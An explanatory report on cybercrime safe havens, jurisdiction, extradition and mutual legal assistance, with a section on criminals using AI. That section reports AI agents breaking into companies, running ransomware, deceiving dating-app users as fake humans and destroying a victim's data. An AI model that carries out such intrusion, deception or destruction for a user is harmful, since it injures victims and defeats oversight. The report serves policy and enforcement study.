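# Safe havens for cybercriminals and cross-border enforcement against AI-enabled crime

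## How can a court reach a suspect in another country?

A safe haven for cybercriminals is a country where a person can commit crimes against victims abroad and, in practice, not face prosecution. The cause may be the country's law, its policy, corruption, or a police force without the staff or training to act. Havens matter more for cybercrime than for most crime because the offender never has to go near the victim. A thief who empties bank accounts over the internet can work for years from a country he never leaves, and the police who take the victims' complaints have no power to arrest him there.

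Police catch few cybercriminals anywhere. *Nowhere to Hide* (D'Urso, 2021), a doctoral thesis on how the United States gains custody of foreign hackers, cites an estimate by the think tank Third Way, based on FBI data, that 3 of every 1,000 cyber incidents lead to an arrest. Safe havens explain only part of this low rate, since investigators often never identify the offender. But sometimes they know the offender's name and home town and still can't bring the person to court. Some cybercriminals now use AI for tasks such as writing fraudulent messages or finding a way into a network. The people who profit still live in some country, and the same rules decide whether a court can reach them.

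### Making law and enforcing it

Lawyers distinguish between prescriptive jurisdiction, a state's power to make rules, and enforcement jurisdiction, its power to arrest, search and seize. A state's parliament may make it a crime to hack its citizens from anywhere in the world, but its police may not fly to another country and arrest the hacker.

The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, which France and Turkey brought before the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish one on the high seas, killing Turkish citizens, and Turkey had put a French ship's officer on trial. The judges found no general ban on applying a state's laws to acts outside its territory, but they held that a state may not exercise its power "in any form" on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Turkey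 won the case, but it had been able to try the officer only because his ship put in at Constantinople, where the police arrested him. If he had sailed straight home, the ruling would have allowed Turkey to charge him but not to send its police into France to arrest him without a rule permitting it.

The ban on enforcement abroad still holds, but the freedom to legislate has narrowed. A state must now show some link between itself and the conduct, according to *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), a paper by European and Chinese lawyers. The offence may begin or end on its territory, the offender or the victim may be its national, or the act may threaten its vital interests. For a few crimes, such as genocide, any state may act without such a link. A victim's country rarely has trouble showing a link, because damage to a computer on its soil counts as part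 of the offence happening there. Article 22 of the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (text reproduced by the Council of the European Union, 2025) requires each party to cover offences on its own territory and allows it to cover offences against its nationals anywhere.

Several countries can claim jurisdiction over the same hacker, and customary international law has no rule for which claim takes priority. But a country can arrest him only on its own territory or with the consent of the state where he is. The UN Convention against Cybercrime doesn't change this. Under Article 5, nothing in the convention gives a party the right to do another state's police work on that state's territory.

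The same limit applies online, but its boundaries are less clear. According to a teaching module from UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, breaking into a computer abroad without the host country's permission can violate its sovereignty, even when the purpose is to trace an attack. Reading a public website hosted abroad is generally acceptable. Ordering a cloud company at home to hand over data it stores overseas falls between these two cases, and van Benthem and colleagues leave open how far international law allows it.

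### Asking for the suspect, and asking for the evidence

Police cannot simply seize a suspect in another country, so they must ask that country for help. Extradition is the formal surrender of a person by one state to another, for trial or to serve a sentence, usually under a treaty. It normally requires dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. If the suspect's country has no law against entering a computer without permission, for example, a request based on that charge fails, however much damage the suspect did. A state may have other grounds for refusing, and many states do not surrender their own citizens at all.

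The traditional remedy when a state refuses to extradite a suspect is the duty to extradite or prosecute. The International Law Commission's *The obligation to extradite or prosecute (aut dedere aut judicare)* (2014) recounts that the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued in the seventeenth century that a state should either punish a guilty person or hand him over. Modern treaties replace "punish" with "prosecute" because the suspect may be innocent. Under the 1970 Hague convention on aircraft hijacking, a state that finds the suspect and does not extradite him must, "without exception whatsoever", submit the case to its own authorities for prosecution.

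Article 37 of the UN Convention imposes a weaker duty to submit a case for prosecution. The duty applies only when a state refuses extradition solely because the suspect is its national, and only if the state seeking extradition asks for a prosecution. Prosecutors need only treat the case as they would a comparable domestic one, so they may lawfully drop it.

States obtain evidence from abroad through a separate process called mutual legal assistance, in which one state formally helps another with a criminal case. The requesting country's central authority sends the facts to its counterpart and asks for a search, a witness statement or records. Under article 40 of the UN Convention, the receiving state may refuse if the conduct is not a crime in both countries (dual criminality), or if it considers that helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. It alone judges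 what those interests are, but it must give reasons for refusing.

All of these duties bind only states that have accepted them. Where a treaty requires ratification, a state consents to its obligations by ratifying it rather than by signing it. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that signing expresses a willingness to continue the process and obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state that never signed can often consent to the same obligations by acceding to the treaty.

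By early December 2026, 96 countries had signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime and three had ratified it, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect, so it does not yet bind anyone. The treaty register in Overheid.nl's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, and lists Russia, China, North Korea and Cambodia as signatories only. The older Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened to states everywhere in 2001, is in force and had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

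### One theft, four countries

A hypothetical case shows how these tools work together. A building firm in country A pays a large invoice that seems to come from its usual supplier. The money goes to a man who broke into the firm's email through a rented server in country B, then used an AI system sold by a company in country D to study the stolen messages and write the false invoice in the supplier's style. He is a citizen of country C and lives there. Suppose, optimistically, that the UN Convention is in force and all four countries have ratified it.

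A's police can investigate within A without another country's permission. The loss happened there, so A's criminal law applies, and officers can copy the firm's mailbox and question its bookkeeper. But the login records lead to an address in B, where A no longer controls the investigation.

A's police want B to provide the server's connection logs and the name of whoever rented it. Logs disappear quickly, so the police first ask B to have the hosting company preserve them. A preservation order under the UN Convention lasts up to 90 days at a time, and B may allow renewals. The police then send the full request for the logs, in a language B accepts. The request can fail because B's central authority has a backlog and nobody renews the order, or because the hosting company kept no logs. Even if B provides the logs, they may show that the server only relayed traffic from another rented machine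 in a fifth country, and A's police have to start again. If the data is in cloud storage, the police may not know which country holds it and so which government to ask.

The best evidence in the case may be the records D's company holds of who opened the account, how they paid, and what they asked the system to do. If the company counts as a "service provider" under the treaty and offers its service in A, A's authorities can order it to produce the subscriber details. The UN Convention does not extend that power to the conversations. If the company has no presence in A, police will probably need D's help to get the conversations. The company may have deleted them, or the account may be under a false name and paid for with a stolen card. If the thief ran an open-weight model on his own computer, there is no company in D to ask, because anyone can download such a model's files and use them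 without the developer.

Suppose the evidence arrives and points to one man in C. A now needs C's police to search his home, seize his laptop and arrest him, and C's courts to send him to A. C may have no law that matches the charge. It may also refuse to send him because he is its citizen, in which case A can ask C to prosecute him instead. But A may need consent from B and D before giving C the evidence they supplied for A's own case. C's prosecutors may then review the file and decide against a trial, or C's government may not answer at all.

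Of the three requests, the one to C matters most, because nothing can make up for its failure unless the thief travels to a country that will arrest him. If the request to B or D fails, a bank record or a careless message may still identify him.

### Where the offenders are

The traces that attacks leave are a poor guide to which real countries resemble C, because an offender in Romania can send spam through hijacked computers in the United States that links to sites in China. For *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index*, Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues (2024) therefore surveyed people who track offenders. They contacted 245 experts, each with at least five years in cybercrime intelligence or investigation, and 92 completed the survey between March and October 2021.

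Each expert could name up to five countries as leading sources of each of five kinds of profit-driven crime: technical products such as malicious software, attacks and extortion, data theft, scams, and money laundering. The experts then rated, from 1 to 10, the impact, professionalism and technical skill of offenders in each country they had named. A country's score for one kind of crime is its average rating multiplied by the share of the 92 experts who named it, times ten. A country that half the experts named and rated 10 on all three measures would score 50 out of 100. The overall score combines all five kinds in a similar way.

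| Rank | Country | Overall | Attacks and extortion | Scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russia | 58.39 | 81.34 | 21.70 |
| 2 | Ukraine | 36.44 | 50.76 | 11.20 |
| 3 | China | 27.86 | 24.24 | 15.83 |
| 4 | United States | 25.01 | 17.68 | 22.72 |
| 5 | Nigeria | 21.28 | 8.41 | 52.17 |
| 6 | Romania | 14.83 | 9.17 | 13.15 |
| 7 | North Korea | 10.61 | 25.33 | 2.17 |
| 8 | United Kingdom | 9.01 | 4.75 | 7.86 |

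The index measures where offenders work and how skilled they are, not how local police respond, so it isn't a list of havens. The United States, in the fourth row, houses a great many cybercriminals, but D'Urso also calls it a leader in prosecuting cross-border cybercrime. According to the University of Oxford's *World-first "Cybercrime Index" ranks countries by cybercrime threat level*, one existing theory holds that hubs grow where skilled people can't find jobs, and testing such explanations is the next stage of the research. Unemployment might explain why a town has hackers, but it wouldn't explain why nobody arrests them.

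A country can also be a haven without ranking high. Cambodia and Myanmar are now notorious for scam centres, where many workers, some of them trafficked, defraud people abroad, but neither country made the top fifteen. The survey closed before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT, and only 11 of the experts came from Africa or South America. Bruce and colleagues told participants to leave out state attackers, but North Korea still came seventh, which may mean that the experts found it hard to separate state attackers from other cybercriminals.

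### Four reasons for silence

If country C has not answered A's request after a year, A cannot tell why from the silence alone. The cause matters because a remedy for one can be useless or even harmful for another.

C may be unable to act, perhaps because it has no law against hacking, or because its only prosecutor who understands digital evidence already has two hundred cases. Money, training and better laws can help, and the technical assistance promised in the UN Convention is well suited to this problem.

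C may instead be unwilling to help. Its police could find the man quickly, but the government regards A as an adversary or sees no reason to spend effort on someone who robs only foreigners. More training would not change that, so A has to offer something C's leaders want or penalize C for refusing.

In other places, officials profit from the crime. The justice ministry may want to cooperate while a local police chief takes a monthly payment from the suspect. A well-documented request can then hurt the investigation, because the chief may read it and warn the suspect.

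Finally, the state may commit the crime itself, through soldiers, intelligence officers or hired hackers. Extradition would then require that government to surrender people who followed its instructions.

Real cases can fall between these categories. American authorities identified Evgeniy Bogachev as the leader of Gameover Zeus, a network of hijacked computers that the FBI estimated had cost victims more than $100 million. D'Urso recounts that he also searched those computers for classified material, including in Ukraine as Russian forces moved into Crimea. Investigators found no specific link to the Russian government, but John Carlin, a former senior US Justice Department official, concluded that Bogachev appeared to be an intelligence asset. When D'Urso wrote, Bogachev was still at large, probably in Russia. That doesn't show whether the government employed him or merely tolerated him,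 since it would have left him there in either case.

D'Urso interviewed 81 US officials about why they so often resort to tactics such as luring a suspect abroad instead of requesting extradition. More than legal barriers, the officials blamed the remoteness and anonymity of the crime, a lack of political will in the host country, and state sponsorship. If they are right, a treaty that gets every country to outlaw the same conduct will help most where the host government already wants to cooperate. But all 81 worked for the country pursuing the suspects, and an official whose request failed may blame bad faith when the other country's lawyers thought the case was weak.

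## How do criminals use AI for fraud, intrusion and extortion?

The invoice thief in the hypothetical case used AI only to study the stolen messages and imitate the supplier. He broke into the mailbox and collected the money himself. Some real offenders now give AI much more of the work. In several cases from 2025 and 2026, an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) did most of the technical work of breaking into companies. People still chose the targets, set up the operation and tried to turn the results into money. This division of labour matters to the police because each person involved is someone they might identify, arrest or persuade to testify.

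### Fraud

Many frauds depend on winning the victim's trust, sometimes over weeks of conversation. That used to limit the number of victims, since one fraudster can only keep up so many conversations at once.

In April 2026 an app studio in China was using Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, to get round this limit. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the studio ran more than 20 dating apps, aimed them at users in the United States and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep chatting. A worker handling one message a minute would get through 480 in an eight-hour day, so the same traffic would require about 350 workers every day.

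The studio still needed people, and about one profile in four belonged to a paid worker. These workers could do what the Claude personas could not, such as appear in a live video call or follow a user on social media, and mainly served to reassure users who might suspect a bot. They wrote little themselves, because a smaller AI model proposed three replies to each message and the worker tapped one.

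In Britain, victims more often report that criminals used AI to lure them. The City of London Police, who lead the country's work on fraud, say investment fraud makes up the largest share of the AI-linked reports they receive. Typically the victim has seen a video in which a trusted public figure seems to endorse an investment. One victim invested after watching such a video, saw fake profits on a trading platform and was pressured to invest more. Only the video needed AI, as fraudsters were running fake trading platforms long before they could fake videos of celebrities. Some victims also believe that criminals cloned their voices to get past telephone banking security checks.

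The UK government's National Assessment Centre concluded in 2025 that criminals were using generative AI and ready-made fraud products to lower the barriers to entry. If so, AI adds new fraudsters as well as helping existing ones reach more people. Many will be out of reach of the British police, since 70% of fraud has an international element, according to a presentation by Report Fraud (2026), the national reporting service.

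### Counting AI-linked fraud

The City of London Police also publish one of the few official counts. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, reports in which the victim named AI as a factor rose from 193 in the 2024–25 financial year to 956 in 2025–26, and the losses in those reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million.

These numbers are small compared with fraud as a whole. In 2025, 34,673 people reported investment fraud and lost £879.8 million, according to Police Professional's *Rising cost of investment fraud revealed* (2026). Even if every AI-linked report had concerned investment fraud, they would make up less than 3% of investment fraud reports and about 1% of the losses.

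Part of the fivefold rise may come from better recording. Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud in December 2025, so reports from the last four months of the later year came through a new system. If that system prompts victims to mention AI, or its staff label such reports more carefully, the count goes up without any change in crime. Victims may also mention AI more often because they have heard more about faked videos than they had a year earlier. A general increase in reporting explains much less of the rise, since reports of investment fraud grew by only 31% in 2025. Monthly figures would help to identify the cause, because a jump in December would suggest an effect of the new system, while a steady climb from April would suggest that criminals were using AI more.

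The average loss per AI-linked report also rose, from about £6,200 to about £10,000. The frauds may have become more convincing, but with so few reports, a handful of large losses could also explain the rise.

The police count also has a large error in the other direction, because it covers only AI that the victim noticed and reported. A victim may learn afterwards that a celebrity video was fake, but has no way of knowing whether an AI model wrote the friendly messages that followed. The users of the Chinese dating apps could not tell the AI profiles from the real ones. The count is good evidence that such cases are becoming more common, but a poor estimate of how many there are.

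### Intrusion

Breaking into a company's network used to require technical knowledge at nearly every step. The attacker had to find a weak point, write or adapt code to exploit it, work out how an unfamiliar network was arranged, and recognise which data was worth taking.

In a case from June 2026, an amateur broke into at least 14 companies and left much of the work to AI. He had copied two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, onto a server he had broken into. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's whole working directory and gave it to OALABS, a security research group. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes what the group found in more than 1,000 recorded sessions. The attacker often gave instructions as vague as "recon this", and Claude found the exposed services, wrote the attack code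 and collected the data.

The agents estimated what the stolen data was worth and eventually listed ways to profit from it, including extortion, but the logs contain no evidence that the attacker made any money. He also asked Claude to improve his CV, which contained his full name, education and a link to his LinkedIn profile. The researchers believe he is a young man living in Addis Ababa.

More experienced criminals use AI agents to attack many companies at once. Anthropic describes several people it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same person also copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 corporate tenants in about 34 hours. An access token keeps a user logged in without a password, and a tenant is one organisation's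 separate area in a shared cloud service. AI agents did nearly all of this work. The number of tenants is a better measure of the effort involved than the number of tokens, because a single copied database can hold thousands of tokens.

AI agents have also made failed attacks very cheap. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Gambit reconstructed from the attacker's own server. Between 10 and 15 September 2026, the operator launched 105 attacks and compromised at least 27 companies to some degree, at a cost of about $25 a target. The agents ran almost unattended and usually got in within a day. The operator took at least 600,000 valid card records from just two of the victims. At $25 each, all 105 attacks would have cost about $2,600, and even if the other 78 yielded nothing, they cost less than $2,000. With costs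 this low, an attacker can target small shops without first judging whether each one is worth the effort.

Some of Gambit's evidence comes from the agents' own logs, which can record successes that never happened. But Gambit also found the stolen data, as well as code for copying card numbers on some victims' live websites. In one case an agent's clean-up routine destroyed the victim's data, which the operator may not have intended.

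Some criminals use AI for reasons other than money. Anthropic found that, in the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist used Claude to attack 42 political parties, media outlets, think tanks and software suppliers in Europe and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist also built a search engine that let anyone search by name for people connected with a political movement.

### Extortion

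An extortionist has to break into a victim's systems and then persuade the victim to pay. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) documented an early case in which AI did much of this work. In about a month, a hacker used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The hacker demanded ransoms ranging from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency (The Japan Times, 2025).

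Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that one sophisticated attacker with AI agents could now do what might once have taken a team. Less than a year later, the man in Addis Ababa managed 14 intrusions without that sophistication.

Established gangs use AI more modestly. Aurora, a ransomware gang, locks victims' data with software and demands payment to unlock it. Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026) names a Belgian chemical company among the victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* puts the number of victims at ten between 8 April and 26 May 2026. The hackers used Cursor, a coding assistant, to scan networks and carry out parts of the attacks, not always successfully. They used it only after they had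 login details or another way into the network, according to The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026). People supplied that first access, and the gang already had its locking software and a website for naming victims. Whether this counts as AI-enabled crime depends on how substantial one considers the work between first access and extortion, where Cursor was used.

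The evidence for Aurora is unusually good. One of its operators left a home directory open on the internet, where the security firm CloudSEK found chat logs, stolen credentials and the locking software. The ransom note in that software matched Aurora's published note exactly, and four of the victims in the operator's files later appeared on the gang's website. Reuters also reviewed data from the attacks.

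In July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig reported a much more automated attack. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes it as the first documented case of ransomware in which an AI agent drove the whole operation. The agent entered through an exposed server, collected passwords, and moved on to a company's production database. It ran more than 600 pieces of code. When one login failed, it diagnosed the fault and sent a working correction within 31 seconds. It then encrypted 1,342 configuration items, the settings that the company's services depend on, and left a demand for bitcoin.

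The agent handled the extortion badly. It destroyed the data and never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the files even by paying. Ransomware gangs make money only while victims believe that payment will get their data back. The bitcoin address in the demand is a standard example from programmers' documentation, which the model may have reproduced from its training data. It is also a working wallet, and Sysdig's Michael Clark can't rule out that it belongs to the attacker.

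The agent relied on a person to set up the operation, rent the servers and choose the victim, Clark said in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*. The main database password came from outside the systems that Sysdig watched the agent search, so someone had probably stolen it earlier. Aaron Walton, an analyst quoted in Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), thinks whoever directed the agent looks distinctly unskilled. That fits Sysdig's account. The agent carried out the attack competently, but nobody involved seems to have known how to run an extortion business.

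### Who chooses the cases

Nearly all of these reports come from companies with something to sell. Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models, and it publishes cases in which it banned the users' accounts. It says these are the most notable and novel cases it has found, not typical misuse. Security firms such as Sysdig and Gambit sell protection against the attacks they describe, and a new kind of attack brings them more attention than a routine password theft.

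Researchers at Cisco Talos collected AI prompt logs that attackers had left exposed on their machines, so no AI company picked the examples. The logs came from hackers of all skill levels, who mostly used closed models, which run on the developer's servers, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). But this method finds careless attackers and misses careful ones who run open-weight models on private computers, so the share of criminals using closed models may be lower than in these logs.

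The recovered servers and logs leave little doubt that one person with an AI agent can break into dozens of companies, but they don't show how common this is. It is also hard to tell how much the same people would have managed without AI, since nobody has a comparison group of criminals who didn't use it. Anthropic notes that the attacks relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords and unpatched systems, and that a human directed every step of several of the most serious ones.

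### What changes for the police

Investigators have several chances to catch a criminal group that needs a programmer, several intruders and a negotiator. One member may holiday in a country that extradites, quarrel with the others over money, or name them in return for a shorter sentence. If an AI agent does the programming and the intrusion, there may be no such accomplice to find. The retail campaign seems to have had a single operator.

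Lone attackers still depend on suppliers. Anthropic describes a market in stolen login details and keys to AI services. The AI keys let a criminal run attacks at someone else's expense. Police can arrest the people who run that market, but a seller with hundreds of anonymous customers knows much less about any of them than a partner would. Police may find more sources of information in fraud cases, since the dating-app studio had employees and a paid workforce who could all describe its operations.

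AI agents also give criminals less reason to live near each other. Criminals find partners and learn the trade in hubs, and someone who gets the skills from an AI model has less need of either. The young man's country, Ethiopia, isn't among the eight highest-ranked in the World Cybercrime Index. One case isn't a trend, but if more follow, requests for help will go to countries that rarely receive them, where prosecutors may have little experience with digital evidence. A lone amateur is also less likely than an established gang to have officials who profit from protecting him, so the obstacle in those countries will more often be a lack of capacity than official protection.

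The speed of these attacks complicates requests for foreign evidence. Anthropic saw one intruder go from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. If an operator attacks 27 companies in a week, the victims may complain to police in several countries. Each force may then see only one modest case and have little reason to begin a long request for evidence from abroad unless someone notices that the cases are connected.

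Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a government or a top criminal gang, but Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign. In 2026 it found Russian state-linked spies, data thieves and the lone French-speaking activist all running AI agents in similar ways. Mistaking a government's hacker for an ordinary criminal can ruin a request to that government for help, because the request tells the hacker's employer what the investigators know.

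Stolen AI keys also make criminals harder to identify, because the AI company's records at first point to the key's owner, who is another victim. Investigators then have to rely on payments, reused servers and mistakes, such as a CV with a name on it. Language helps only a little, because a prosecutor has to know which country to ask for help. The Aurora hackers, for example, speak Russian, but so do people in a dozen countries.

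## Why do extradition requests for cybercrime suspects fail?

Once investigators know who a suspect is and which country he lives in, they can ask that country to extradite him. This often works. D'Urso reviewed US Justice Department press releases and found that extradition was still the most common way for American prosecutors to gain custody of a cybercriminal abroad. When a request fails, the official reason is usually a legal rule. But a government can often find a way around the rule if it wants to help, and there are several rules it can cite if it wants to refuse.

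### Treaties and citizenship

The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so China had no obligation to hand over Xiang Li, who ran a website from Chengdu that sold pirated engineering and defence software worth more than $100 million.

The lack of an extradition treaty doesn't always protect a suspect. Two governments can make an agreement for a single case, and Article 24 of the Budapest Convention can stand in for an extradition treaty between its parties. A government can also deport a foreigner under its immigration laws. The Maldives had no extradition treaty with the United States in July 2014, when its police arrested Roman Seleznev, a Russian who had stolen card numbers from the payment systems of restaurants and shops. After talks with US officials, the police told him to leave on the next available flight, a US Secret Service jet to the American territory of Guam.

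A country cannot deport its own citizens in this way, and many countries do not extradite them either. Article 61 of Russia's constitution forbids it, and Article 8 of China's extradition law requires a refusal if the suspect is a Chinese national. Xiang Li would have been safe from extradition in Chengdu even with a treaty, however strong the evidence against him. Governments that do not shelter hackers have such bans too. France, for example, does not extradite its citizens to the United States, on the principle that French courts should try them.

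Other countries do extradite their own nationals. In July 2026, Kosovo arrested Hektor Avdyli, a 21-year-old from Kosovo, at the request of the FBI and the US Justice Department. Starks (2026), in *Indicted Kosovo credit card theft suspect extradited to US*, reports that the FBI had secretly bought more than 27,000 card numbers from an online seller it later identified as Avdyli, whose hard drive allegedly held 2.7 million. He is reportedly the nephew of a former member of parliament, but by late November he was in Milwaukee awaiting trial.

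### Crimes in one country only

Dual criminality once protected some hackers completely. In 2000, prosecutors in the Philippines dropped their case against a student suspected of releasing the ILOVEYOU virus, which had spread to millions of computers, because no Philippine law covered what he had done. The lack of such a law also ruled out extradition.

D'Urso expected missing cybercrime laws to still be a serious obstacle to extradition, but his interviewees said they were not. By the time of his study, 177 countries had reformed their laws on cybercrime and electronic evidence. Where a country still has no hacking law, prosecutors can usually charge an older offence such as fraud. One American prosecutor said that no country had blocked an extradition on this ground in recent years.

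Many treaties also exempt political offences, but countries disagree about what these are. American courts largely confine the exemption to acts committed as part of an uprising or similar conflict, while courts in continental Europe ask whether the political side of an act outweighs the ordinary crime. A hacker who works for a government might argue that his hacking was spying and therefore a political offence.

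Su Bin, a Chinese businessman whom Canadian police arrested in 2014, could have argued that his offense was political. He had helped Chinese air force hackers steal the plans for an American military transport plane. The argument would have been weak, because the hackers stole the plans from a private company, Boeing, and he hoped to profit from selling them. He agreed to go to the United States, so no Canadian court ruled on the question. The French-speaking activist who used Claude to attack political parties would have a better argument in a continental European court, because money was not the motive.

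### Gary McKinnon and Lauri Love

Courts and ministers can also refuse a request because of what extradition would do to the suspect. In 2002, American prosecutors charged Gary McKinnon, a British man, with breaking into 92 military and other national security computers and deleting critical files. He admitted entering US government computers but said he was looking for evidence of UFOs, according to the BBC's *Gary McKinnon extradition to US blocked by Theresa May*. British courts approved his extradition, but May blocked it.

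In October 2012 Theresa May, then Home Secretary, blocked Gary McKinnon's extradition to the United States. McKinnon had Asperger's syndrome and depression, and she concluded there was a high risk that he would kill himself. She told Parliament that she based her decision on Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment (Hansard, 2012).

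D'Urso thinks politics played a part. McKinnon had a great deal of public sympathy, and Alan Johnson, a former Home Secretary, accused May of acting in her party's interest. In the same month, Britain extradited Syed Talha Ahsan, who also had Asperger's and depression, to face terrorism charges. The contrast fits D'Urso's view that voters and ministers take hacking less seriously than violent crime. But we can't tell from two cases whether the outcomes differed because of the charges or the medical evidence.

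After the McKinnon case, Parliament gave judges a new ground for refusing extradition, the forum bar. It applies if the suspect did a substantial part of the alleged crime in Britain, as a hacker working from home there always does, and if extradition would not be in the interests of justice. The judge must weigh a fixed list of factors, such as where the harm occurred, what the victims want, whether the evidence could be brought to Britain and how close the suspect's ties to the country are. British prosecutors can prevent a refusal on this ground by certifying, for example, that they have formally decided against a trial in Britain because they lack admissible evidence.

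According to *The Forum Bar* (Min, 2018), Lauri Love, a British and Finnish citizen, was the first person in a reported case to avoid extradition on this ground. The United States accused him of stealing data from NASA, the US Army, the Federal Reserve and others in 2012 and 2013. Dual criminality was not an obstacle, because Burnett and Ouseley (2018), in *Love v USA*, matched the American charges with British offences such as conspiracy to defraud. They also rejected the suggestion that the United States was claiming too wide a jurisdiction.

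A lower court had decided that the factors favoured extraditing Love because the harm had occurred in the United States, all of the more than twenty witnesses lived there, and an anonymous FBI informant might have refused to testify in Britain. In February 2018 the judges Burnett and Ouseley overturned that decision, holding that the forum bar applied and that extradition would be oppressive because of Love's physical and mental condition, according to Crimeline's *Love v Government of United States of America*. The two courts applied the same list of factors and reached opposite results, so a country seeking a hacker's extradition from Britain can't be sure how a judge will decide.

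### Rival requests

A suspect's own government may file a competing extradition request. In July 2017, Greek police arrested Alexander Vinnik, a Russian on holiday, because the United States accused him of laundering billions of dollars through a cryptocurrency exchange. Russia then filed its own request, over a much smaller fraud, and Vinnik agreed to go there. A Greek court approved the Russian request that October, but in 2018 France also requested him. Greece sent him first to France, where a court convicted him of money laundering. He reached the United States in August 2022, five years after his arrest.

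American officials told D’Urso that Russia often files its own extradition requests, either to bring a citizen home or to cause delay. One prosecutor said the Russian charge might concern a loss of $5,000 when the American indictment alleged $15 million or more.

Delay helped Farkhad Manokhin avoid extradition to the United States, which wanted him over a scheme that had cost victims $100 million. Police in Sri Lanka arrested him in 2017 while he was on a family holiday. Russia filed a competing extradition request and sent its current and former ambassadors to court. While the case dragged on, Manokhin got bail and fled to Russia.

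D'Urso found that when two governments request the same suspect, the result often depends on which one the arresting country needs more. A government can also apply pressure without filing a request. Two weeks after Canada arrested Su Bin, Chinese agents arrested a Canadian couple who worked for a Christian aid group. The couple's lawyer said China had made it clear that it wanted to stop Canada from extraditing Su.

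### Arrests during travel

Russia's ban on extraditing its citizens binds only Russia, so a Russian hacker who goes on holiday to Greece loses its protection. American prosecutors therefore often keep an indictment secret and wait for the suspect to leave Russia.

When a suspect travels to a country that might extradite him, investigators may have only a few days to act, which is too short to prepare a full extradition request. They instead ask for a provisional arrest, in which the local police hold the suspect while the full request is prepared. Investigators used this method to catch Vadim Polyakov, who had resold thousands of e-tickets stolen from StubHub users. One of his associates posted a holiday photo from a Spanish beach, and investigators noticed a third man's foot in it. Another photo showed the name of the hotel, which confirmed that Polyakov was a guest. Spanish police arrested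 him within 24 hours, and Spain extradited him eight months later.

Sergei Filimonov, a Russian web developer, appeared in court in Atlanta on 4 September 2026 after the country of Georgia extradited him. Prosecutors say that he and others bought search-engine advertisements that led bank customers to fake login pages, then used the stolen passwords to transfer money out of the customers' accounts. *Russian suspect in bank account takeovers is extradited to US* (Warminsky, 2026) reports that the FBI had identified at least 19 victims and confirmed losses of about $14.6 million. Filimonov pleaded not guilty. Russia's constitution could not protect him from extradition once he was outside Russia, whether he was visiting Georgia or living there.

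Georgia has extradited cybercrime suspects to the United States before. In 2018 it extradited Andrei Tyurin, whom American prosecutors accused of taking part in a hacking campaign against major financial institutions (U.S. Secret Service, 2018). In October 2022 its police arrested Dariy Pankov, a resident of Russia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Malware Developer Arrested And Extradited To The United States*. Georgia, Cyprus and Thailand extradited three Russian suspects to the United States between June and early September 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026).

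Extradition can take a long time even after an arrest abroad. Searzhudin Aktulayev, the suspect from Cyprus, arrived in August 2026 to face charges over malicious files sent to some 80,000 freelance workers. The Moscow Times dates his arrest to May 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *Russian hacker faces up to 20 years in prison* dates it to May 2021, so the process took either 15 months or more than five years. Sometimes the arresting country releases the suspect, as Armenia did with the alleged ransomware leader Oleg Nefedov.

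It's hard to say how many suspects police can catch by waiting for them to travel abroad. Several of D'Urso's interviewees said that cybercriminals rarely travel for pleasure, and their work gives them no reason to cross a border. The suspects arrested on beaches may be a careless minority, and each arrest that makes the news gives the others a reason to stay at home.

### Luring suspects abroad

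Police can lure a suspect who won't travel by inventing a reason for him to make the trip. D'Urso studied whether the United States uses lures, kidnapping and other methods that bypass the suspect's government more often against cybercriminals than against terrorists, drug traffickers or other international offenders. The US government keeps no data on how each defendant came into its custody, so he relied on his 81 American interviews, ten more with officials from eight other countries, and case studies of six prosecutions that involved lures.

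Nineteen of the Americans said that lures were more common, or that officials were more willing to use them, in cybercrime cases. Six disagreed, and the rest did not make the comparison. D'Urso discounts those six answers because the officials had either never worked on such a case or disliked the methods. He may be right, but officials who had used lures could equally have overestimated how common they were. He found no kidnappings for cybercrime, since officials did not think a nonviolent offence justified the risk.

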